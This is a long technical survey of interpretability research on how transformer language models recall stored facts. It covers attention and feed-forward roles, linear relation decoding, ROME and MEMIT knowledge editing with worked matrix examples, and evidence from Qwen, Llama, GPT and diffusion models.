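In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) looked more closely at extraction, again mainly in Pythia 2.8B. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so they could split its direct logit attribution score between the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. They classed a head as a subject head if the subject's share was more than ten times the relation's, and as a relation head if the relation's share was more than ten times the subject's.

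For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component contribute to the answer.

| Component at the final token | Reads mainly from | Tokens it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Subject | Attributes of the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | Relation | Many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain" |
| Mixed heads | Both | "Italy" above all, but also other countries |
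| Feed-forward layers | Vector at the final token | Many countries, with no preference for "Italy" |

Subject heads often supply attributes that are irrelevant to the question. One favoured "basketball" even when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads favour much the same countries whatever the subject. The model answers "Italy" because that is the answer both groups support.

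The researchers illustrate the principle with a test for divisibility by 6. A network could add 1 if a number is divisible by 2, add another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtract 1.5. The number 6 scores 0.5, while 4 and 9 score −0.5 and 5 scores −1.5. Only multiples of 6 have a positive score, although no single part of the network checks for divisibility by 6.

This changes the third step considerably. In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation determines which attribute attention extracts. In the additive account, the relation also directly supports a whole class of answers, and attention extracts several attributes whether or not they fit the relation. The two accounts are compatible, because the relation can still influence how strongly a subject head attends to the subject.

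The additive account could also explain why models recall facts in one direction only. A lookup that runs from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" does not help the model get from "Paris" to "Eiffel Tower". Chughtai and colleagues consider their evidence for this indirect. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Early results also suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

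Other researchers call such groups of components knowledge circuits. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) isolated circuits in GPT-2 Medium that make up less than 10% of the model's full graph of connections. The circuit for its example, "The official language of France is French", contains relation heads and "mover heads", which read from the subject. It also lists "mixture heads", which combine both roles, and *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) uses the same three categories. Because these categories draw on the work of Chughtai and colleagues, the two papers extend the additive account to other models more than they independently confirm it.

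### Reading out a relation with one matrix

If the subject's vector already contains the answer, reading it out might be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single matrix per relation could do it:

o ≈ β · W · s + b

Here s is the vector at the last subject token in an intermediate layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. W and b are the same for every subject of a relation, such as "plays the instrument". The researchers estimated W by measuring how small changes in s affect o and averaging over eight example subjects. This estimate made the changes in o too small, so they multiplied it by a constant β greater than 1.

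The test covered 47 relations in GPT-J and included only subjects for which the model answered correctly. For almost half of the relations, the matrix gave the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. The same method worked much worse on the subject's input embedding, so the matrix depended on information that the early layers had added.

Linear methods failed almost completely on some relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Failures were most common when the answers were names of people or companies, possibly because there are too many such names for a single layer to encode linearly.

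The researchers also used the inverse of W to change the model's answers. To change Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, they calculated the necessary change to s and applied it in the running model. For the relations they examined in detail, this was as effective as inserting the vector of a subject that already had the desired answer, such as a real guitarist. The model therefore uses the information that W extracts from s, at least for these relations.

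The readout can find facts that the model fails to state. The researchers misled GPT-J on 11,891 prompts, for instance by twice repeating that the capital of England is Oslo. The model then ranked the true answer first in only 2% of cases, but applying the matrix to the vector at the last mention of the subject ranked it first in 54%. So the first step can succeed even when the final answer is wrong.

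*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) applied the same agreement test to 28 relations in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Agreement correlated closely (0.86 to 0.90) with how well a linear map fitted the internal vectors. But according to the paper, agreement can be too high when the model and the matrix both keep giving one default answer. If a model answers "English" for most people's native language, a matrix that always produces "English" will look accurate without using any information about the person.

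### Two facts in one answer

Some prompts require the model to combine facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

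Researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. They then traced which features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely answer. The Dallas features also raised the likelihood of "Austin" directly, without going through the Texas features.

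The trace describes a substitute for the model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

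The swap is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. It doesn't show how common this is, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones. Their method also copies the attention pattern from the original model, so it cannot explain why a head reads from one token and not another.

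### Which blocks must process the subject?

The experiments on enrichment above mostly identify ranges of layers. Hochman and colleagues searched for the individual blocks that each fact requires in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using two operations they call lock and isolate.

Lock freezes the subject's vectors after a given block to test whether they are already sufficient. On average they were sufficient by about block 5 in Llama and block 8 in Qwen, but some facts needed 15 or even 20 blocks.

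Isolate passes the subject through only a chosen set of blocks, while the skipped blocks process a different subject. Any attention head that reads from a skipped block therefore picks up information about the wrong subject. If the model still gives the right answer, the skipped blocks were unnecessary.

The search starts at the embedding and makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the researchers' example, the prompt is about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, and the skipped blocks process Bill Gates instead. Jumping to block 5 changes the answer to "English", but jumping to block 4 preserves "German". The search then jumps from block 4 to block 8, and continues this way until the subject's vectors are sufficient.

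As the earlier figures showed, these primary paths often skip blocks, and most facts also have an alternative path that ends deeper in the model. The alternative paths averaged 9.5 steps in Llama and 10.5 in Qwen, several more than the primary paths. For about a third of prompts in each model, the beginning of one path also worked with the end of the other. A block's role in recalling a fact is therefore not fixed.

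An experiment by Hochman and colleagues strongly supports a separate extraction step. They let the subject's vectors develop until they were sufficient to produce the answer, then replaced them with another subject's vectors from that point on. The model lost the answer in more than 99% of cases, so later tokens must still read from the subject's vectors after enrichment is complete.

But the steps overlap. In half of the primary paths in Llama and 64% in Qwen, at least one block also had to pass information about the right subject directly to later tokens. In about 15% of all paths, this transfer was necessary from the first block, before the researchers expected any specific attribute to be available.

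They also checked whether the model forms a recognisable representation of the subject's identity before answering. A decoding method recovered the full name from 13% of primary paths in Llama and 9% in Qwen. Either the model usually recalls the fact without forming such a representation, or the method fails to detect most of the representations that do form.

The alternative paths show that deeper blocks can supply the answer when an intervention forces the model to rely on them, much as other components compensate in self-repair. The model may not use these paths in normal runs, and Hochman and colleagues suggest they could be leftovers from training.

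The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the skipped blocks received the subject's latest vectors instead of another subject's, these paths ended at block 17.7 rather than 13.9 in Llama, and at 20.9 rather than 18.1 in Qwen. The primary paths barely changed.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that the idea of facts stored in specific feed-forward layers is simplistic, and that models distribute each fact across several layers. Their results clearly show that models need more than one block to recall most facts. The results are less decisive about where facts are stored, because a necessary block may retrieve the fact, prepare the subject's vector for retrieval or convert the result into a usable format. The search also does not separate the attention layer from the feed-forward layer within each block.

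### How much of the three-step account survives?

Later experiments support the broad sequence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the subject's vectors are sufficient after about five blocks on average. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Agarwal found that the subject starts to control the final token only around layer 20. The two experiments used different prompts and criteria, but a gap of about 15 layers is hard to explain unless the model retrieves information at the subject well before using it at the end.

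The claim that attention selects a single attribute has held up less well. Attention heads also extract unrequested attributes, and other components add support for every answer of the right type. Some facts, such as who led a country in a particular year, also depend on a condition outside the subject and relation. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two routes for such facts in four open models. In one, the year changes what the vector at the last subject token represents, and attention then reads the result. In the other, information about the year goes directly to the final token, where feed-forward layers turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models used both routes for most prompts, and the two contributions added up.

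There is good evidence that early feed-forward layers do the enriching in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 2.8B. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the evidence only narrows it down to whole blocks, so it is less certain how much the attention and feed-forward layers each contribute.

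## Does editing a layer show that a fact was stored there?

A successful edit shows that a layer can control a model's answer, but the original fact may still have been stored elsewhere. Meng and colleagues hoped to show that the fact was stored in the layer they edited. After tracing recall to the middle feed-forward layers, they tested whether changing the weights of one such layer would rewrite a fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), worked very well, and researchers have since argued about what its success means.

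### The rank-one edit

ROME treats the output matrix W₂ of one feed-forward layer, written W below, as a linear associative memory. The key k is now the whole vector of neuron activations at the last subject token, and the value v is the layer's output there, so W·k = v. The columns of a matrix K are all the keys that the layer already stores.

The edit links a new pair, k\* and v\*, while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible. Call the change to the weights D. If W already fits the stored pairs as well as any matrix can, D adds a squared error of

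‖D·K‖² = trace(D · C · Dᵀ), with C = K·Kᵀ

The new matrix must also satisfy (W + D)·k\* = v\*. Minimising the error under this constraint requires D·C to be a column vector times k\*ᵀ, so D is a column vector Λ times (C⁻¹·k\*)ᵀ. The constraint then determines Λ:

new W = W + Λ · (C⁻¹·k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − W·k\*) / ((C⁻¹·k\*)ᵀ·k\*)

Λ points from the layer's current output towards the new one, and (C⁻¹·k\*)ᵀ determines which inputs the change affects. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. The edit changes the stored outputs as little as possible, but it can alter nearly every entry of W.

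Suppose a two-dimensional memory stores the Eiffel Tower under the key (1, 0) and the Louvre under (0.6, 0.8). Both have the value (1, 0), where the first entry is the score of "Paris" and the second that of "Rome". The memory's matrix W then has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). To move the tower to Rome, the output for its key has to change by the column (−1, 1). The simplest way is to multiply this column by the tower's key, written as a row, and add the result to W. ROME instead multiplies the column by (C⁻¹·k\*)ᵀ, which is (1, −0.75) here.

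| Matrix | Rows of W | Output for the Eiffel Tower | Output for the Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5), (0, 0) | (1, 0), Paris | (1, 0), Paris |
| Edited without C | (0, 0.5), (1, 0) | (0, 1), Rome | (0.4, 0.6), Rome |
| Edited with ROME | (0, 1.25), (1, −0.75) | (0, 1), Rome | (1, 0), Paris |

The correction by C leaves the Louvre fact unchanged because (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the Louvre's key. A real layer stores far more keys than it has dimensions, so some interference between facts is unavoidable. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the layer's activations on Wikipedia text.

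The vector k\* is the average of the neuron activations over texts that end with the subject's name, each with a different random opening. The vector v\* is found by gradient descent, which searches for an output vector that makes the model predict "Rome". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", to preserve the model's general representation of the subject. All weights stay fixed during the search, and v\* is whatever vector has the desired effect when the later layers process it.

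### Spreading the change over several layers

The same group's next method, MEMIT, changes many facts at once. Put the new keys into the columns of K₁, and let R contain the differences between the desired and current outputs. The change to one layer is then

D = R · K₁ᵀ · (C + K₁·K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

ROME forces the new output to be exact, whereas this formula compromises between old and new associations. In the example above, it would move the tower's output only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). A setting that scales C controls the balance, and reducing C to a tenth of its value would move the output 91% of the way.

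MEMIT also divides the change between neighbouring layers, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* explains in its derivation. It first finds the change required in the residual vector after the last layer in the range, then edits the layers from the bottom up. With four layers, the lowest supplies a quarter of the change, the second supplies a third of what remains, the third supplies half of what is then left, and the top layer supplies the rest. Each edit alters the inputs of the layers above, so MEMIT recalculates the keys and the remaining change after every step.

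### Early results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, editing one fact at a time. The table shows the share of prompts on which the intended object, old or new, was more probable than the other.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
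| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on both paraphrases and neighbours. It also worked in GPT-J, with 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbours. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

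The researchers then tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token, and success on paraphrases peaked at the 18th layer, within the early site found with causal tracing. They took this agreement as evidence that the middle feed-forward layers store the facts. But the editing and tracing curves are both averages over many facts, so they would agree even if a fact with an unusually late trace were just as easy to rewrite in an earlier layer.

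### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues checked this with the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J. They applied ROME to each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Here P is the probability of the new, false object. Raising P from 0.20 to 0.96 gives a score of 0.95. For each fact and layer, they compared this score with the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored the five feed-forward layers around that layer.

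If edits worked best where a fact was stored, and tracing found that place, rewrite scores should rise with tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also used regressions to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores tracing effects could explain.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
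|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, the trace explained only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in ROME's scores. This is partly because the scores were so high that they barely differed between facts edited at the same layer. They averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

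This ceiling doesn't fully explain the result. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one or five layers, on several editing tasks. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of the variation unexplained, but adding tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. They also found no useful relationship between tracing results and editing success in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, when measuring success on paraphrases or neighbours, or when using only the trace at the last subject token.

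### Making the edit more like tracing

Inserting a false fact is different from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing task that are closer to causal tracing. Their example is the Autonomous University of Madrid, which the model places in Spain.

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more probable |
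| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more probable |

The trace did not help with erasing or amplifying a fact, just as it did not help with replacing one. Only fact forcing with fine-tuning gave a clearly positive relationship, with the trace explaining an additional 3% of the variation, compared with about 1.5% in other experiments. The noisy input must be responsible, because fact amplification has the same target but showed no such effect. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even for it the best strategy was to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

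These experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters. Tracing still has one practical benefit, because it drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### How an edit can succeed in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that other layers supply. They hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

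This could happen in two ways. The edited layer could outweigh the unchanged ones, as in the example with invented logits at the start. An edit in an early layer could also change the subject's vector so much that later layers no longer process it as the Eiffel Tower and stop contributing "Paris". In both cases, the weights that held the original fact stay the same. ROME's search for v\* makes such an override likely, because it adjusts the new vector to account for what the later layers do.

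The redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found in newer models are also consistent with this explanation, since several sets of blocks could each produce the same answer. But Hase and colleagues point out that swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They leave open why a single edit can still work across so much of the model.

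If an edit can work well in a place the information did not come from, a successful edit cannot confirm that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues raise the same doubt about the many studies that check a proposed location by changing the model there.

### Looking inside an edited model

Friedman and Song examined what MEMIT edits change inside Gemma-2-2B. Their method, Circuit-Diff, traces features through a substitute network, as in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compares the attribution graphs from before and after an edit. They tested 500 CounterFact edits, each made to layers 3 to 10 of a separate copy of the model, and used the same substitute network throughout.

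After an edit, 94.4% of the features in the average graph were new, and 27.2% of those in the original graph had disappeared. To filter out incidental changes, the researchers measured how much features changed on neighbouring prompts, whose answers should stay the same. Only 14.0% of features on the gained side and 3.2% on the lost side had changes larger than 99% of these incidental ones.

Many of the raw changes may come from the substitute network, which was trained on the unedited model. A score for how much of the model's computation the substitute network's features capture fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts but hardly changed on neighbouring ones. Training the substitute network further did not restore the score.

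Friedman and Song tested whether the selected features matter by activating them in the unedited model for 24 of the edits. The top 5% of newly appeared features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their influence on that answer. Once they applied the filter, their selection was no better than this simpler method at suppressing the old answer. The comparison is therefore better at finding what promotes the new answer than what supported the old one.

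In the Eiffel Tower example, new features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, which are among the layers MEMIT had changed, and more appeared at the final token in late layers. The features that vanished were mainly at the final token in layers 15 to 25. They included one that responds to the Louvre and one that responds to the Grand Palais in Paris.

MEMIT had not changed the weights of those late layers, so their Paris features must have stopped activating because their input had changed. This would happen whether the edited layers had originally stored the fact or merely passed on information that other layers needed to retrieve it. Some new features recurred across a dozen unrelated edits and had no recognisable meaning. Friedman and Song suspect that the editing method itself produced them.

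### Writing an association by hand

An edit can also insert an association that the model never had, so there is no original location to find. Oskin did this with one spare neuron in a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, and calculated the neuron's input and output weights from the model's existing weights, without gradient descent.

The target token rose from rank 578 to rank 1 in the model's predictions, while loss on other text increased by 0.25%. Using a rank-one edit to bring the target into just the top ten increased that loss 40 times as much. One neuron is therefore enough to hold a new association, but this does not show that training normally stores facts that way.

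A vector written by a neuron before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the output, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. This difference could help explain why the choice of layer predicted edit success so well in GPT-J while the trace of the particular fact did not.

Oskin also built an association that took effect only where a chosen token had occurred earlier in the text. An added attention head marked the token, and a neuron two layers above it detected the mark. Neither component had any role in the original model's knowledge.

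### Two diffusion models

The June 2026 study *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also compared tracing with editing in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The researchers moved a MEMIT edit through each model, four layers at a time, and compared the success rate at each depth with the average tracing effect there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits still worked much deeper in the model.

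An error in the trace is an unlikely explanation. Two other methods, one using gradients and one knocking out feed-forward layers, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream. The methods agreed on which layers mattered for recall, but many other layers were just as good for editing.

The close match in LLaDA does not contradict the results for GPT-J. The match is between two average curves across depth, the kind of comparison Meng and colleagues had made, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether a particular fact's trace predicts where that fact is easiest to edit. Two average curves that both decline in later layers can match closely even if the traces for individual facts do not predict where those facts are easiest to edit.

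*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also shows that an edit can fail even when it is made in a suitable layer. Almost all new answers in CounterFact are a single token, so the researchers used a dataset with longer ones. The table gives the share of edits after which the model wrote the complete new answer. LLaMA and Qwen are ordinary models of similar size that write from left to right.

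| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

The search for the new value had used only prompts in which every answer token was masked. When a diffusion model writes a longer answer, it reveals some tokens before others, and the edit often stopped working partway through. Including partly revealed answers in the search raised success on four-token answers to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream. The edited layers were the same as before, so the earlier failures did not mean the location was wrong.

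### Paraphrases and implied facts

ROME's early scores use a lenient criterion: the new object only has to be more probable than the old one. A stricter test is whether the model writes the new object. After a batch of 500 CounterFact edits, LLaDA wrote it for 91% of the edited prompts and Dream for 97%, but on paraphrases the rates were 56% and 51%. These models and edits differ from those in the early tests, so the difference from the early scores is not due to the criterion alone. Friedman and Song also cite an evaluation of longer texts in which edited models applied the new fact inconsistently.

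If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy, and visitors from London would need a different train. ROME's formula does not enforce any of these consequences, because its search for v\* uses only the new statement and the model's general description of the subject. Even the reversed statement needs its own edit.

Some related knowledge may change along with the edited fact. In Friedman and Song's example, one of the new features at the subject's name promotes "Italy", and others in late layers concern Roman history, mythology and the papacy. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Curie had invented the first vaccine. This detail is consistent with the edit but invented, so an edited model can produce a plausible story around a new fact without inferring what the fact implies.

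### Damage to other facts

Edits can also change answers that should have stayed the same. In ROME's formula, the layer's output for another key k changes by Λ · (C⁻¹·k\*)ᵀ·k. This change therefore depends on how much k overlaps with the edited fact's key, k\*, after the correction by C, and the keys for unrelated subjects can overlap.

In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) used overlap to predict such side effects before making an edit. They measured overlap as the cosine of the angle between two facts' residual vectors, taken at the last subject token just after the layers that editing methods usually target. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between overlap and change was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for an earlier gradient-based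 method.

Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of facts per model to cover a wide range of side effects, which makes high correlations more likely than in a random sample. The result still suggests that the targeted layers use similar vectors for many facts, so an edit there rarely affects only one fact.

The damage accumulates over a long series of edits. In *LyapLock*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-3-8B, 100 at a time. Earlier editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, left the models with almost no ability on other language tasks. Those methods limit the side effects of each edit but not the total across edits.

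Wang and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on the average disturbance to existing associations. Whenever the running average exceeds it, their method gives more weight to preserving old outputs in the next edit. The models then performed stably on other tasks, even after 20,000 edits. After 10,000 edits, an average of 94.4% of the new answers were correct, compared with 82.5% for the best earlier method. That earlier method still changed most of the chosen facts in models that could do almost nothing else. A high editing score therefore does not even show that the rest of the model's knowledge is intact.

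## Do attention layers store facts as well?

Attention layers can store facts, because part of each head works as a fixed table that links one token to others. It is harder to establish how much trained models use this capacity.

Suppose a head gives all its attention to one position, where the normalised residual vector is x. Write W_V and W_O for the head's value and output matrices. If we ignore the final normalisation, the head changes the logits by

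change in logits = W_out · W_O · W_V · x

All three matrices are fixed after training. Applying them to the embedding of every token gives a table with one row for each token the head might attend to and one column for each token that might come next. If the row for "Paris" has a high entry under "France", the head makes "France" more likely whenever it attends to "Paris". The query and key matrices only determine how much attention "Paris" receives.

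*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses this table to score heads without running the model. A head's score for the relation between countries and capitals is the share of pairs, such as France and Paris, in which the capital's entry is among the highest in the country's row. A head with a high score could supply such facts, but whether it does depends on where it attends.

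The table handles one token at a time. A head that reads "Michael" and "Jordan" separately adds their two rows, and the sum cannot single out one full name. To store facts about names that span several tokens, a head has to read a vector in which earlier layers have combined the parts.

The table's entries also cannot be set independently. For a head in GPT-2 XL, the table has 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns, or about 2.5 billion entries, but the head's value and output matrices contain only 204,800 weights. The value matrix reduces each input to 64 dimensions, so the table's rank is at most 64.

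Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, proved that low rank need not limit the number of facts if only the top answer counts. Even rank 2 is enough. If 1,000 subjects are spaced evenly around a circle, each answer points in the same direction as its subject, and the score is the cosine of the angle between subject and answer, then every subject scores highest with its own answer. But the right answer scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score 0.99998, so the scores would have to be about 100,000 times larger to give the right answer a lead of 2 logits.

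### How much one attention layer can memorise

Wong also gives a small example of a single head that stores facts. The head always splits its attention equally between a person and a relation, and its table is as follows.

| Token the head reads | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

For "Astrid born in", the average of the two rows is 0 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore, so the head outputs "Singapore". For "Astrid lives in", it outputs "Malaysia". Bernard's and Colin's rows outweigh the rows for both relations, so the output is always "Singapore" for Bernard and "Malaysia" for Colin. The head has stored six facts, but even in a table this small, no single row holds Astrid's birthplace. Astrid's row is empty, so the output comes entirely from the row for "born in", which acts as a default for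 anyone without a strong entry.

To measure capacity, Wong trained tiny transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. The models were at most six dimensions wide and had up to four heads. The experiment randomly paired 364 models with 548 random databases of up to 200 facts, for a total of 3,947 pairings. Training took up to 2,000 passes through the data.

Wong measured each database by its rank, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to build it, so facts that follow a common pattern add less. The databases had about 1.8 facts per unit of estimated rank. The estimate for a model was

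model rank ≈ width of the stream + number of heads × width of each head's values

A model of width 4 with two heads and three-dimensional values has a rank of about 10. The size of the database such models could memorise depended on how confident their predictions had to be.

| Requirement for the right answer | Largest database rank, relative to the model's rank |
|---|---|
| Highest logit | About 8 times |
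| Probability of at least 75% | 3 to 4 times |
| Probability of at least 95% | 1 to 2 times |
| Probability of at least 99% | Less than 1 |

Accuracy rose as a head's values became wider and its queries narrower by the same amount. This is consistent with the value and output matrices holding the facts while the query and key matrices mainly direct attention.

The results agree with the theory that either kind of layer can store facts, but they don't completely isolate the effect of the attention heads. The models also had a direct path from the embedding to the output, which the estimate counts as part of their rank. And without a feed-forward layer, a model has to store most of its facts in attention, so the experiment shows what attention can learn when there is no feed-forward layer.

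### Early attention in Qwen models

Large pretrained models have both attention and feed-forward layers, and most evidence for storage in feed-forward layers comes from the GPT family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe and colleagues compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. For each model, the researchers chose 100 CounterFact statements that it completed correctly and ran three tests at the last subject token, called restoration, severing and knockout. Restoration and severing follow the causal tracing experiments of Meng and colleagues. For knockout, the researchers set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the top 50 decoded tokens were still related to the subject.

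The knockout score is a looser version of the attributes rate that Geva and colleagues used. Two words match if they are similar enough according to a second language model, so "bike" matches "bicycle", but "movie" falls just short of matching "cinema".

In most GPT and Llama models, restoration and knockout both pointed to early feed-forward layers. In Qwen2.5 and the Qwen-based DeepSeek models, early attention also had a large effect. In the 1.5-billion-parameter versions, this effect was concentrated in the fourth layer. Severing gave a different result. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared when the researchers severed the layers where each kind of effect was most concentrated.

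| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this measure, attention mattered more in GPT-2 XL than in either Qwen-based model. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to a weakness in the severing test. They argue that attention can pass information along other routes when one is blocked, whereas a feed-forward layer works on each token separately. They therefore give more weight to the knockout results and conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

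The model families also differ less clearly than this conclusion suggests. GPT-2 Large showed a clear early attention effect in the restoration test. Llama 3.2 3B did not, but knocking out its early attention layers caused a marked drop. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. In the Qwen family as a whole, the restoration test showed effects in both kinds of layer.

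### Storing a fact or joining a name?

Early attention could matter simply because it joins the tokens of a name so that feed-forward layers can look the name up. Restoring its output would then bring back the clean name, and knocking it out would leave later layers with only a fragment of it. Severing attention would have little effect, as it did in GPT-J. This would also explain the large effect of severing feed-forward layers, which would still have to retrieve the fact.

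In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this joining step directly. They took words that a model normally reads as one token and split them in two, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". Near the end of the network, they measured how closely the vector at the second piece matched the model's usual vector for the whole word. Llama-2-7B reconstructed "poor" well from its pieces but failed with "error", split into "err" and "or".

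Since both words end in the same piece, the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. In pairs like this, copying the output of attention layer 1 from the successful word to the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them. In pairs that shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the output of feed-forward layer 1 closed 53%.

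The attention output pointed only slightly towards the whole word. It carried information about the first piece, and the feed-forward layer combined this with information about the second. The same intervention had about an eighth of the effect on ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found related evidence in GPT-2's weights, where some heads link the last piece of a word such as "sapiens" to the piece before it.

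Busigin and Pinter found the two stages in all twelve models they tested, none of which was a Qwen model. They also excluded names that a tokeniser always splits, since such names have no single-token version for comparison. Their results show that early attention often joins words without storing facts about them, but do not explain why Qwen should differ from Llama. Joining was fast in Llama-2-7B and GPT-J too, and both belong to families in which Choe and colleagues mostly found recall in feed-forward layers.

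Choe and colleagues tested the rival explanation with 100 statements whose subject was a single token, so attention had no name to join. Early attention still mattered more in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and DeepSeek models than in GPT models, so joining names can't be the whole explanation. But an attention head can also attend to the subject's own position and transform its vector into a form that later layers need. The restoration test would give the same result whether this step added a fact or only prepared the vector.

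Another experiment suggests that early attention in Qwen does something very general. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed all attention heads in layer 0, the first layer, and tested factual recall. Accuracy fell by 97% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 93% in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 36% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Removing a single layer-0 head also disrupted the Mary and John task, in which the answer is already in the prompt, reversing the 1.5B model's preference for the right name and reducing the 7B model's by 90%. The loss of factual recall is therefore poor evidence that layer 0 stores facts.

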